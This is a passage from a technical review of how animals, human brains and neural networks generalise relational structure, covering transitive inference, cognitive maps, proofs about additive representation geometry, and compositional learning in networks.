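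*The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* (Yang and Maass, 2026) explains the end effect with a single model neuron whose output is the item's value. Whenever the neuron gets a training pair wrong, or right by too small a margin, a simple rule raises the winner's value slightly and lowers the loser's. Training only raises A's value and only lowers E's, but moves the middle items' values both ways. With ten items, the neuron needed about 94 corrections on average to get the whole order right. In *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026) also found that ordinary least-squares estimation, with no assumption about order, generalises to new pairs and does better on pairs whose items are further apart.

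People's choices sometimes match the table. The participants in *When logic fails*, a study of implicit transitive inference, reliably chose B over E but were at chance on B against D and on C against E. The gap between B and E is the largest of the three in the table's first two rows. Someone reasoning logically from the premises should get all three right.

The values are not simply a record of past rewards. Jensen and colleagues gave four macaques seven-item lists in which the earlier item of any pair was correct but later items earned more water: one drop for correctly choosing A, two for B, and so on up to six for F. If a monkey trained on neighbouring pairs chose E and F equally often against each neighbour, F would earn three drops on average (six against G, none against E) and E only two and a half. Yet E is the right choice when the two appear together. Algorithms that learned only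 from reward never got more than 60% right in this condition, even when they trained on all the pairs. The monkeys did much better, and their errors fitted a representation of the items as positions on a line. The experiment rules out one way of learning the values, but it doesn't show that the monkeys stored relations, because a position on a line is still one number per item.

Species and individuals probably differ in how much they rely on association. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength* states its finding in its title, while *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* concludes that an associative model alone cannot explain some hens' choices.

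### Where a single number fails

A learner that has only one number per item cannot learn some relational tasks, such as a ranking with an exception in which the sixth-ranked team always beats the fourth-ranked one. Cheng and Lippl show that a learner with entries for pairs of items can store the exception, but the exception distorts the values of the other items, and the learner may then put the seventh item above the third. Small language models that they fine-tuned on invented sports results made the same kinds of mistakes, but usually ranked new pairs correctly when there was no exception.

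Joining two lists is also hard. Suppose that a learner knows A to D as one list and E to H as another, with values of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 in each. It now learns that D beats E. If it changes only those two values, by equal amounts, D rises to 0.5 and E falls to −0.5. F, at 0.5, still beats C, at −0.5, and D now beats C too. Both results are wrong. To get the order right after a single new fact, the learner has to shift the values of whole lists. Brain imaging data that Yang and Maass discuss show that people can merge learned orders into a larger one. In *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, networks trained on many different lists developed two strategies for learning a new one, and only the better one could link lists.

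Not every network finds the simple solution. Lippl and colleagues found that networks generalise poorly when they substantially change their representations during training, although such changes help on many other tasks. Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, trained networks on neighbouring pairs from a seven-item list. All 200 of their feedforward models got every new pair right. They also trained recurrent networks, which have to remember one item until the other appears. Between 65 and 200 of every 200 recurrent networks succeeded, depending on how they set up and penalised the weights. Every recurrent network had learned the training pairs perfectly, so the failures came from the networks' inductive bias.

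### Same and different

A learner that assigns each item a value can easily make transitive inferences, because it can compare two items' values to tell which ranks higher. Sameness depends on the relation between the items, so adding a score for one item to a score for the other cannot give the right answer for all pairs. Many animals find sameness harder than transitive inference, which is expected if they generalise using item values.

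Pigeons can learn to peck one button when a screen shows 16 identical pictures and another when it shows 16 different ones, and they carry this over to new pictures. But they tend to treat a pair of different pictures as "same". One explanation is that they respond to variety, which psychologists measure as entropy. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0 bits, 16 different ones have 4 bits, and two different pictures have 1 bit, which is nearer to 0 than to 4. A pigeon that judged by the relation between the pictures would treat the pair as "different".

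In relational matching-to-sample, the subject has to match one relation to another. It might see two circles and then have to choose between a pair of triangles and a square with a star. The triangles are correct because they are the same shape as each other, as the circles are. Most monkeys need very long training to learn this, if they learn it at all. Chimpanzees do better if they have previously learned plastic tokens for "same" and "different". The tokens may help because they give the chimpanzee an object that stands for the relation, which it can match like any other object.

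In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli accepted that many animals perceive relations, including sameness and relative size. But they thought only humans had "relational reinterpretation", the ability to treat perceived relations as instances of abstract ones, with roles that anything can fill. In their view, a chimpanzee may see that two pairs are equally varied without grasping that they share a relation. The matching task cannot distinguish these possibilities, since two circles and two triangles both have an entropy of 0.

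Later evidence has not settled the matter. Smirnova and colleagues (2015) trained two hooded crows to match single properties, such as colour, shape and number. The crows then passed the relational matching task without training on it. This weakens the claim that relational matching requires language or long training, but it doesn't answer the objection about entropy. Other comparative psychologists see more continuity between humans and animals.

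Comparisons between species are less informative than they seem about what generalisation requires. An animal that fails at relational matching lacks something the task needs, but because the task tests relations, the failure does not show that the animal generalises badly elsewhere. Wasps and fish can learn an order from some pairs of items and apply it to pairs they never trained on, which they could do by learning a value for each item.

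### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

Navigation requires a richer structure than a single line. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued in the 1940s that animals carry a "cognitive map" of their surroundings, and later researchers found neurons that could be part of one. A place cell in the hippocampus, a brain region on which memory depends, fires when the animal is in a particular place. A grid cell in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fires at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice. When the animal enters a different room, the arrangement of the places where place cells fire changes, but grid cells of the same group that fired at neighbouring spots in the old room still do so in the new one. The entorhinal cortex therefore seems to represent structure that all rooms share, while the hippocampus represents the particular room the animal is in.

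Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, turned this idea into a neural network. It receives a series of observations and the action or relation that led from each to the next, and it has to predict the next observation. Suppose that it walks round a square, going south, east, north and west, and sees a motorbike, a book, a table and a chair. The last step brings it back to the motorbike. It can predict this on its first walk, even though it has never gone from the chair to the motorbike, in four steps:

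1. It keeps a vector *g* for its position and updates it after every action, using weights learned for that action. Training has to give different places different vectors, and the same place the same vector whichever way the network arrives. South, east, north and west must therefore lead back to the starting vector.
2. It encodes what it observes in a separate vector *x*, which contains nothing about position.
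3. It binds the two by multiplying them into a table of products, *p*, and stores this in a fast memory, which strengthens the connections between units that are active together.
4. To predict, it updates *g* for the next action and uses the new *g* to retrieve the stored table for that position, from which it reads off *x*. At the starting position the stored object is the motorbike.

Errors build up as the network repeatedly updates its position, so it also uses its current input to look up where it received similar input before.

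The table of products is Smolensky's tensor product, with positions as roles and objects as fillers, except that the role vectors are learned instead of chosen by hand. Whittington and colleagues fixed the architecture, including the separation of position from content, and the network learned the position vectors and the rules for moving between them by training on many environments. In a new environment with the same kind of layout, the network keeps those rules and only has to refill the fast memory. In one of their examples, a lattice with 42 links, a learner that knows the structure can predict every link after an 18-step walk that visits every point, while a learner that doesn't know it has to travel along every link.

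The same procedure works for relations that are not spatial. "Uncle" can be an action that changes the position in a family tree, and it must lead to the same place as "father" followed by "brother". Given that Bob is the brother of Cat, who is Fran's mother, Whittington and colleagues' trained network answered "Fran" when asked for Bob's niece. After being shown a new list in order, from A down to E, it correctly answered "B" when asked what is three places above E. A learner that assigns values has to start again with every new list, whereas this network has already learned how lists are structured. Experienced monkeys seem to have done something similar. In *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) began each seven-item list with a block of trials on only the last pair, F and G, in which F was always the correct choice.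 Monkeys that had been through many such lists learned to expect new items to rank above F, even though F had been correct every time so far.

The network also developed units that behave like grid cells, place cells and several other types of cell found in the brain, although its training rewarded only good predictions. Its behaviour suggested that place cells keep some of their relation to grid cells when they rearrange between rooms, whereas researchers had assumed that the rearrangement was random. Whittington and colleagues found this pattern in recordings of both kinds of cell. This makes the network a good candidate for a theory of the hippocampus. The network also shows that separating structure from content and binding them again is sufficient for generalisation, but not whether a network without that separation would have done as well.

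### Structure in the human brain

Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, looked for reusable structure with functional MRI, which measures blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Volunteers saw sequences of pictures whose order followed the links of a hidden graph. Two of the four graphs were hexagonal lattices, like a map of a flat surface, and two consisted of clusters, like groups of friends. The two graphs of each kind differed in size and used different pictures, so they shared only their general pattern of links.

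This design makes the usual comparison impossible, because no picture in the smaller lattice corresponds to a particular picture in the larger one. Mark and colleagues found the patterns of voxels that explained most of the variation in activity during one graph, then measured how much of the variation during the other graph the same patterns explained. They had first tried the method on recordings from mice in two environments, where activity patterns among grid cells carried over from one environment to the other almost completely and those among place cells carried over much less.

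In people, the patterns in the entorhinal cortex carried over between the two lattices. Mark and colleagues found no clear evidence that the patterns carried over between the clustered graphs, and suggest that shortcomings of the experiment may be the reason. Another possible explanation is that the entorhinal cortex is specialised for map-like structure, in which case its code would not be a general-purpose format for relations.

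*Hippocampal spatio-predictive cognitive maps adaptively guide reward generalization* (Garvert, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) connected such maps to choices. Over three days, 48 people learned where 12 cartoon monsters lived in a virtual arena, and then chose between pairs of monsters to earn points. A monster's location determined how many points it was worth. In each of two contexts, the choice task left out two monsters, and at the end participants rated how much these were worth. They correctly rated the more valuable one higher. People who remembered the layout less accurately tended to make larger errors about the missing monsters (a correlation of 0.37).

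Participants could generalise from two kinds of map. A spatial map records how far apart the monsters are, and a predictive map records which monsters a person tended to meet one after another while exploring. The predictive map is a clear case of associative structure, and it influenced choices even though it was irrelevant to the points. A model that combined both maps fitted best for an estimated 68% of people, against 23% for the spatial map alone and 8% for the predictive map alone. People who relied more on the spatial map made smaller errors. For monsters they had already chosen between, a simple record of past points explained their ratings better than any map, so people seem to use structure mainly when they can't rely on memory.

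Brain scans showed both maps in the hippocampus. As the choice task went on, the spatial map became stronger and the predictive map weaker. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, tracked which map better predicted the points. The participants therefore had both maps at once and had to learn which was relevant, a problem that having relational structure does not solve by itself.

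Courellis and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, recorded single neurons in 17 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients learned which button to press for each of several images. From time to time, the rules changed without warning, switching the correct responses to all the images at once. A patient who understood this could make one mistake, realise that the rules had changed, and respond correctly to images not yet seen under the new rules.

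To test whether neurons represented the context in a reusable form, Courellis and colleagues fitted a linear readout to distinguish the contexts in some conditions, then tried it on others. For hippocampal neurons, it worked only in sessions where patients made the inference. Some patients began to make the inference only after the experimenters explained the rule, and their hippocampal activity took on similar geometry. This is stronger evidence than finding a map in everyone who succeeds, because the structure appeared along with the ability in the same kind of subject doing the same task.

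But this is still a correlation. Learning the rule might produce both the correct choices and the tidy geometry, without the choices depending on the geometry. To show that they do, an experimenter would have to disrupt only the geometry and see whether the inference failed. Damage to the hippocampus is a much less specific test. Even if transitive inference depends on the hippocampus, as Whittington and colleagues say, this shows that a human or rat brain needs the region, not that it needs the codes found there.

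An ordered internal structure can also lead people to generalise consistently but not always correctly. In *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input*, people who had seen the same few comparisons formed stable rankings that differed from person to person and departed from the true order. Patterns of brain activity followed each person's own ranking.

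Finally, learners can pass the same test with different internal codes. Some of the recurrent networks that Kay and colleagues trained held the first item's rank in memory, reversed its sign during the delay, and added the second item's rank, in effect subtracting one rank from the other. Other networks also scored perfectly but used different dynamics. In a large experiment, people's behaviour on the task did not match that of the networks that used the intuitive subtraction. Finding one of these codes in a brain would therefore not rule out the others.

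## Proofs about the geometry of representations

Only a proof can show that every learner that generalises must use a certain code. Uselis and colleagues have given one for attribute structure. Under their conditions, a network that generalises to all unseen combinations of attributes must represent each input as a sum of parts, one for each attribute. Changes in different attributes must also move the representation in perpendicular directions.

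### Three requirements

The theorem concerns a combination grid with *k* two-valued attributes, which gives 2<sup>k</sup> combinations. A fixed encoder turns each combination into a vector. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce errors, then trains a separate linear readout for each attribute on some of the combinations.

Uselis and colleagues prove the theorem for two rules about which training sets are valid. Under the first, a training set is any 2<sup>k−1</sup> + 1 combinations, one more than half the grid. Under the second, it is any one combination plus the *k* combinations that differ from it in a single attribute. With ten attributes, a training set contains 513 of the grid's 1,024 combinations under the first rule and 11 under the second.

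The readouts must then meet three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination, there is some region of the vector space where the readouts give exactly that combination as their answer.
- Transferability: whichever valid training set the readouts learn from, they classify every combination in the grid correctly.
- Stability: readouts that learn from different valid training sets assign the same probabilities to every input. If a picture shows a cat, retraining on other valid pictures should not make the readout lean towards "dog".

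Let *c*<sub>i</sub> be the value of attribute *i* in combination *c*, and *z*(*c*) the vector for that combination. If the readouts meet all three requirements, each attribute has two vectors, *u*<sub>i</sub>(0) and *u*<sub>i</sub>(1), such that for every combination

*z*(*c*) = *u*<sub>1</sub>(*c*<sub>1</sub>) + *u*<sub>2</sub>(*c*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *u*<sub>k</sub>(*c*<sub>k</sub>),

and for any two different attributes *i* and *j*

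(*u*<sub>i</sub>(1) − *u*<sub>i</sub>(0)) · (*u*<sub>j</sub>(1) − *u*<sub>j</sub>(0)) = 0.

For ten two-valued attributes, 20 vectors therefore generate all 1,024 representations. Only changes in different attributes have to be at right angles. For example, the step from blue to red must be at right angles to the step from circle to square, but the vectors for red and blue can be at any angle to each other.

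### Four shapes in a plane

A representation with two entries can place a red square at (1, 1), a blue square at (−1, 1), a red circle at (1, −1) and a blue circle at (−1, −1). Each point is then the sum of a colour vector, (1, 0) for red or (−1, 0) for blue, and a shape vector, (0, 1) for square or (0, −1) for circle. Changing blue to red moves a point by (2, 0), and changing circle to square moves it by (0, 2), at right angles to the first move.

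When a linear readout can separate the training examples, gradient descent moves it towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Suppose the red circle is missing from the training set. The closest red and blue points are the two squares, so the colour boundary is the vertical line *x* = 0, halfway between them. The red circle has *x* = 1, so it falls on the red side. Leaving out any other point instead gives the same boundary, which also classifies the missing point correctly.

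Now put the same four items, in the same order, at (2, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−2, −1). They are still sums of parts, since red is always (2, 0) away from blue and square is always (2, 2) away from circle. But these two steps are no longer at right angles. A readout that trains on all four items finds the diagonal *y* = *x*, which separates the colours perfectly. With one item missing, the result depends on which one it is:

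| Missing item | Colour boundary | Answer for the missing item |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | *y* = *x* | Red (correct) |
| Blue square | *x* = −1 | Red (wrong) |
| Red circle | *x* = 1 | Blue (wrong) |
| Blue circle | *y* = *x* | Blue (correct) |

Without the red circle, the closest red and blue points are again the two squares, at *x* = 2 and *x* = 0, so the boundary is *x* = 1. The red circle, at *x* = 0, falls on the blue side. A linear readout could correctly classify the colour of every item from this representation, but training on three items does not always produce that readout.

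### Why the parts must add up

The proof treats the trained readout as the maximum-margin classifier, scaled so that the training examples nearest the decision boundary score exactly 1 on one side and −1 on the other. If the training set consists of one combination and its single-attribute neighbours, exactly one example differs in colour from all the rest. That example is the only one on its side of the colour boundary, so it is the nearest there and scores exactly 1 or −1.

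Each combination in the grid is the only example of its colour in some valid training set. Stability makes the readout the same for all of these sets, so every combination scores exactly 1 or −1 for colour, whatever its shape. The second arrangement of shapes violates this. When the red circle is left out of training, the readout scores the red square 1, the blue square −1 and the blue circle −3, so the colour score depends on shape.

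The boundary of a maximum-margin classifier cuts the shortest line between the two groups in half. Uselis and colleagues calculate the scores of the other attributes along this line and show that it must run from the odd one out to the combination that differs from it only in colour. If *w* is the weight vector of the colour readout, the step between these two combinations is 2*w*/|*w*|². The readout is the same everywhere, so the step is too. Changing blue to red therefore moves a square and a circle by the same vector. The same is true of every other attribute, so each representation is a sum of vectors, one for each attribute value.

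Changing the shape does not change the colour score, so the shape step has a dot product of zero with the colour weights. The colour step is parallel to those weights, so it is at right angles to the shape step.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the parts add up and their steps are at right angles, the readouts generalise from every valid training set and are the same whichever set is used. For two-valued attributes, this geometry is therefore necessary and sufficient for what they call compositional generalisation.

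The proof of necessity relies mostly on stability. Suppose the red circle in the first arrangement moves from (1, −1) to (1.2, −1). Readouts trained on any three items still classify the fourth correctly by colour and shape. But the step from blue to red is now 2 for squares and 2.2 for circles, so the four points can't all be sums of a colour part and a shape part. Only stability excludes this arrangement, because the colour boundary shifts from *x* = 0 when the red circle is missing to *x* = 0.1 when the red square is. Uselis and colleagues give more extreme examples, in which linear readouts classify the whole grid perfectly although a sum of parts accounts for only about a third of the variation in the vectors. They call exact stability an idealisation and suggest that later work should relax it.

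So the theorem shows that a network must have additive parts if its readouts are to be identical, and always right, whichever valid training set they learn from. It does not show that every network that handles unseen combinations must have them. One could object that nobody needs readouts to be identical, but a system whose answers depend on which examples were in its training data can't be relied on for untested combinations.

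### How many dimensions the attributes need

Divisibility alone requires a representation to have at least as many dimensions as there are attributes. A linear readout for a two-valued attribute divides the space with a flat boundary. In a plane, three attributes give three lines, which create at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight combinations of attribute values has no region of its own. In general, *k* boundaries in *d* dimensions create at most C(*k*, 0) + C(*k*, 1) + … + C(*k*, *d*) regions, where C(*k*, *r*) is the number of ways of choosing *r* items from *k*. This total is less than 2<sup>k</sup>, the number of combinations, whenever *d* is less than *k*.

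The number of values per attribute does not affect this limit, because ten sizes, for example, can lie along a single line and the readout can choose the nearest. When Uselis and colleagues optimised vectors and readouts together, the number of dimensions needed depended on the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. About *k* dimensions were enough when the values of an attribute competed for the highest score, but about 2*k* were necessary when the loss treated each value as a separate yes-or-no question. Under a stricter requirement, that every correct value get one fixed score and every incorrect value another, at least 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) dimensions are needed for *n* values per attribute. For ten attributes with ten values each, that is 91 dimensions instead of 10.

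### Do trained models have this geometry?

Uselis and colleagues tested three families of vision models: CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. CLIP and SigLIP learn from captioned images, though SigLIP uses a yes-or-no loss, and DINO learns from images without captions. They used image collections that include every combination of a set of attributes, such as 39,168 pictures of animals with varying backgrounds, sizes and textures. To estimate the part for "small", for example, they averaged the vectors of all the images of small animals. They then added up the parts for each image and measured how much of the variation in the vectors these sums explained, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

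The trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6. A network with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the images, and always lower than the trained models on the same images. Before scoring, Uselis and colleagues discarded the directions that no attribute readout used and rescaled the rest so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the score. The leftover variation was spread over many directions, with no sign of a second simple structure.

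The angles were also roughly what the theorem requires. The average absolute cosine, which is 0 for directions at right angles, was between 0.09 and 0.12 for directions belonging to different attributes and between 0.53 and 0.55 for directions within one attribute. In the random network, the average across attributes was 0.32.

Uselis and colleagues trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and found that models with a better additive fit were more accurate on unseen ones. The correlation held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened where accuracy was close to its maximum. It also held for readouts made from CLIP-style text queries, including on images of unlikely adjective-noun combinations.

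This correlation across models does not show that additive geometry causes the accuracy, since better training could improve both. The models are also far from having the additive geometry the theorem requires, because a fit of 0.5 leaves half of the variation unexplained. They can still recognise many unseen combinations because the theorem concerns perfect and stable generalisation, and these models are not perfect and have not been shown to be stable.

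### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only linear readouts, but it still applies to networks with nonlinear layers, because we can count those layers as part of the encoder and apply the theorem to the last layer. It therefore constrains only the representation that the final readout uses, and earlier layers can have any geometry. The theorem also requires the vector for an input to be independent of the question about it, so it doesn't cover a system that processes an image again after receiving a question.

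The proof covers only attributes with two values. Uselis and colleagues assumed the natural extension to attributes with more values in their tests, but did not prove that it is necessary. The theorem also assumes that the encoder stays fixed and only the readouts are retrained, whereas developers usually train an encoder once, on one dataset. A theorem about retraining the encoder might have a different conclusion.

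The most important limit for relational structure is that the grid contains only attributes. One can try to fit the cat and the person into it by making the item on top one attribute and the item at the bottom another. The theorem then requires the vector for a scene to be the sum of a part for "cat on top" and a part for "person at the bottom", so each pairing of item and position has a separate vector. The hard case for such a code is a model that has never been trained on a person on top, which the theorem does not cover because every valid training set includes both values of every attribute.

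### Where additive structure fails

A network with additive representations still has to use them, and some tasks require more than reading off one attribute at a time. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) worked out which tasks a learner with such representations can generalise on. They studied kernel models, which keep their representation fixed and learn only a linear readout. Ordinary networks behave approximately like kernel models when they are very wide or when their initial weights are large.

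Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle, for example, is as similar to a red square as it is to a blue circle. The representation may also have entries for whole combinations, which allows the model to fit any training data. They prove that the model's output is always a sum of learned values, one for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred in training. For an input with two components, this gives

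- *f*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*b*) + *f*<sub>12</sub>(*a*, *b*) if the pair was in the training data
- *f*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*b*) if the pair is new.

This generalises the formula for transitive inference. An order passes the test because a difference between two ranks is a sum.

Transitive equivalence does not pass. In this task, six items belong to two hidden groups, A, B, C and D, E, F, and the learner has to judge whether two items belong to the same group. From "A goes with B" and "B goes with C", it should conclude that A goes with C. Suppose that a positive score means "same", and that four pairs are new: A with C, D with F, A with F, and D with C. The right answers require

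*f*<sub>1</sub>(A) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(C) > 0 and *f*<sub>1</sub>(D) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(F) > 0,

*f*<sub>1</sub>(A) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(F) < 0 and *f*<sub>1</sub>(D) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(C) < 0.

The two scores on the first line add up to the same four terms as the two on the second. To get all four pairs right, that total would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of values works. More training on the same pairs cannot help, because the obstacle is the form of the function the model applies to new pairs.

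The proof assumes ideal representations, so Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested 1,800 networks that researchers had trained to separate the attributes of simple images. These representations were much messier than the theory assumes, but none of the networks generalised systematically on transitive equivalence.

Networks that change their representations can do better. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained plain networks with one hidden layer on the task. With large initial weights, the networks behaved like kernel models and failed. With tiny ones, they had to learn their own features, and they answered the new pairs correctly. Each hidden unit gave identical weights to equivalent items, so a unit that had learned about A with B and B with C also responded to A with C. The networks had in effect learned which group each item belonged to, although the groups were never labelled in training.

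This is the opposite of what Lippl, Kay and colleagues found for transitive inference, where networks that changed their representations a lot did worse. The two tasks look alike, but only equivalence needs a new feature, one that represents group membership. The same training method can therefore improve generalisation on one relation and harm it on another.

The result also depended on how the items were presented to the network. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks, which process images through small local filters, on pairs of handwritten digits. With one digit on top of the other, the networks did not generalise at all. They generalised better the further apart the digits were, presumably because the filters could then treat each digit separately.

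### Solvable tasks that still go wrong

Even when a sum of values could solve a task, training may settle on the wrong sum. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, every symbol has a hidden value from −4 to 4 and the model has to add two of them. The training data contain only pairs that include the symbol for 0. Let *S* be the share of the representation that encodes each single symbol, with the remaining 1 − 2*S* devoted to the pair as a whole. For a new pair, the model's answer is the right one multiplied by

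*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*),

where *p* is the number of symbols that appear in training together with every other symbol. Here *p* is 1. With *S* = 0.4, *m* is two thirds, so the model gives about 4.7 for 3 + 4. With four such symbols in place of one, *m* rises to about 0.89. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this shrinkage a memorisation leak. As in transitive inference, the preference for small weights shifts some of the work to entries for particular pairs, and these are no use for new ones. Convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers trained on pairs of images showed similar shrinkage.

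In another task, a context signal determines which of two features gives the answer. Each feature has six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The training data leave out every case in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. As a result, the context alone predicts the answer in two thirds of the training cases. When the first feature gives the answer, for example, 18 of the 27 training cases have the answer "category 1", but all the missing cases have the answer "category 2". Many models learned to rely on the context, so they were wrong more often than chance on the missing cases. When fewer cases were left out, relying on the context worked less well in training, and the deep networks did better than chance on the missing cases.

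The representations in these tasks had the attribute structure that the combination grid requires, but the models still failed. Even when a representation separates attributes, a model trained on it may not learn to use them separately. This may be why earlier experiments gave conflicting results about whether such representations help, since small changes in depth or in the training data could turn success into failure.

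### Matching the steps of a task

Networks that solved transitive equivalence gave items in the same group the same internal code. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, makes a condition of this sort the basis of a general theorem. Li describes a task as a sequence of steps, each of which a separate component of the network carries out. According to the theorem, a network provably generalises to new combinations if and only if it meets three conditions:

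- Its components connect in the same way as the steps of the task.
- On the training data, no component uses one code for two intermediate results that differ.
- On the training data, no component uses two codes for the same intermediate result.

Li's smallest example has three binary inputs and the target (*x*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>2</sub>) ⊕ *x*<sub>3</sub>, where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. The network trains on all eight possible inputs except 100 and 110. Its first component receives *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and its second receives the first's output and *x*<sub>3</sub>.

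For the input 100, the first component has to process the pair (1, 0), which appeared in the training input 101. The correct intermediate result is 1. The second component then has to combine a 1 with *x*<sub>3</sub> = 0, as it did for the training input 010. Both steps therefore occurred in training, but only if the network uses the same code for (1, 0) as for (0, 1). If it uses separate codes, the second component has received the code for (1, 0) only alongside *x*<sub>3</sub> = 1, and nothing in the training data determines its output when that code is combined with *x*<sub>3</sub> = 0.

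The training data must also rule out codes that are too simple. Without the inputs 001 and 011, the network could ignore *x*<sub>1</sub> and let the first component pass on *x*<sub>2</sub>, which would give the right answer for every remaining training input. Li also had to add random noise to the first component's output and penalise large values, so that the network would keep only the distinctions its answers depend on.

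Over 25 runs, the network that met all three conditions answered every test input correctly. An ordinary network that received all three inputs at once got them all wrong, as did networks that violated any one condition. They scored zero instead of 50% because the answer equals *x*<sub>2</sub> in every training input that starts with 1, but is the opposite of *x*<sub>2</sub> in both test inputs.

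Li checked the whole theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, so the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. However, the proof that the conditions are sufficient is more informative than the proof that they are necessary. To prove sufficiency, Li shows that on a new input each component receives something it already received in training, so a correct network stays correct from one step to the next. To prove necessity, Li assumes that a network cannot provably generalise unless its components receive only familiar inputs at test time. Given that assumption, a network that answers everything correctly is itself a valid way of dividing up the task, and it trivially matches itself. The necessity proof therefore does not show that a network must use the steps that a person would recognise.

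Li concludes that designers need prior knowledge of a task's structure, but this supports the strictest reading of "needed" only for people who want a guarantee. The networks that solved transitive equivalence in Lippl and Stachenfeld's experiments were not designed with such knowledge, yet they learned a shared code for each group. That result could not have been guaranteed in advance, and it did not occur when the digits overlapped.

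### How relations come to compose

The proofs so far concern attributes, pairs of items and steps of a task, and relations have no representation of their own. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) analyses networks that represent each relation separately. Every entity has a position in a space, and every relation is a displacement that is the same wherever it applies. To learn that Bob is Ann's father, the network adjusts the positions and the displacement until Ann's position plus "father" gives Bob's position. Following two relations in a row means adding their displacements, so the displacement for "uncle" should equal "father" plus "brother", but the network has to learn this from facts.

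Some sets of facts determine the law and others do not. Suppose that the network learns three facts: Bob is Ann's father, Carl is Bob's brother, and Carl is Ann's uncle. If it fits all three exactly, then

Ann + father = Bob, Bob + brother = Carl, Ann + uncle = Carl.

Adding the first two equations gives Ann + father + brother = Carl, and comparing this with the third gives uncle = father + brother. If the third fact is instead "Ed is Dina's uncle", and the network has no other facts about Ed or Dina, it can fit this fact with any displacement for "uncle" by placing Ed wherever that displacement leads from Dina. The training facts still cover fathers, brothers and uncles, but they no longer imply that uncle = father + brother.

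Rydel's criterion represents each fact as a row of numbers, with 1 for the starting entity, 1 for the relation, −1 for the entity it leads to and 0 elsewhere. The law is another such row, with 1 for "father", 1 for "brother" and −1 for "uncle". The facts determine the law if and only if its row is a weighted sum of the rows for the facts (and for any entities whose positions the designer has fixed). Otherwise some networks fit all the facts perfectly but violate the law, and more training on the same facts can't remove the ambiguity.

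A law that the facts determine still takes time to learn. In the simplest network, its error after *t* passes through the data is a sum of terms that shrink at different rates:

error(*t*) = Σ *a*<sub>k</sub> *ζ*<sub>k</sub>(0) e<sup>−λ<sub>k</sub>t/τ</sup>.

Each term belongs to one pattern in the training facts. λ<sub>k</sub> is larger when the facts constrain that pattern more strongly, for instance because they appear more often. *ζ*<sub>k</sub>(0) is the initial error in the pattern, *a*<sub>k</sub> is how much the law depends on that pattern, and τ depends on the learning rate and the amount of data. Laws that depend on weakly constrained patterns appear late. The set of λ values is the spectrum in the title of Rydel's paper.

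Rydel trained networks on 16 such laws at once, in 200 artificial worlds. In the simplest networks, the median time at which a law began to hold for new facts ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 passes through the data. In networks with three layers, which learned faster, the range was only 1,125 to 1,400. Rydel predicted the timing from the initial weights and the training facts alone, with a median error of zero at the resolution of the measurements.

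In another experiment, Rydel pretrained networks on facts that left a law undetermined, then added a single fact that settled it. After 2,000 more training passes, networks with two or three layers answered all the withheld questions correctly, and single-layer networks 77%. Without the extra fact, the deeper networks answered 3% correctly and the single-layer networks 11%. Adding a single fact also linked two sets of entities that the networks had learned separately, after which they got nearly all of 80 new comparisons between the sets right.

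Learners with one value per item, by contrast, could not join two lists by changing only the values of the two items in a new fact. Rydel's networks kept training on the old facts along with the new one, so moving one entity forced its neighbours to move too. This caused 468 of 600 networks to get at least one old fact wrong, though all but one of them later recovered.

Rydel's results imply that a low score on new combinations has two possible causes. The training data may leave the answer open, in which case a network can succeed only if its inductive bias favours the right answer. Or the data may determine the answer, but the network needs more training. One cannot tell which from test scores alone, but in Rydel's worlds one can check before training whether the data determine the answer.

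These are linear networks in artificial worlds, and the form of relational structure is built in, because the designer chose to represent each relation as a displacement. The networks used facts only to learn which displacements compose. Not all relations work this way. If Bob and Carl are brothers, applying the "brother" displacement twice must lead back to the start, so that displacement is zero. Bob and Carl then share a position, and if Bob is Ann's father, the network cannot distinguish him from her uncle Carl.

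## Proofs about what an adaptable agent must have learned

Uselis and colleagues assumed a type of readout and worked out what the representation behind it must look like. Richens and Everitt (2024) started from behaviour instead. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, they proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever generates its data. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal. The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent works or how it learned, so it covers a neural network, a hand-written program and a doctor.

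### Causes and interventions

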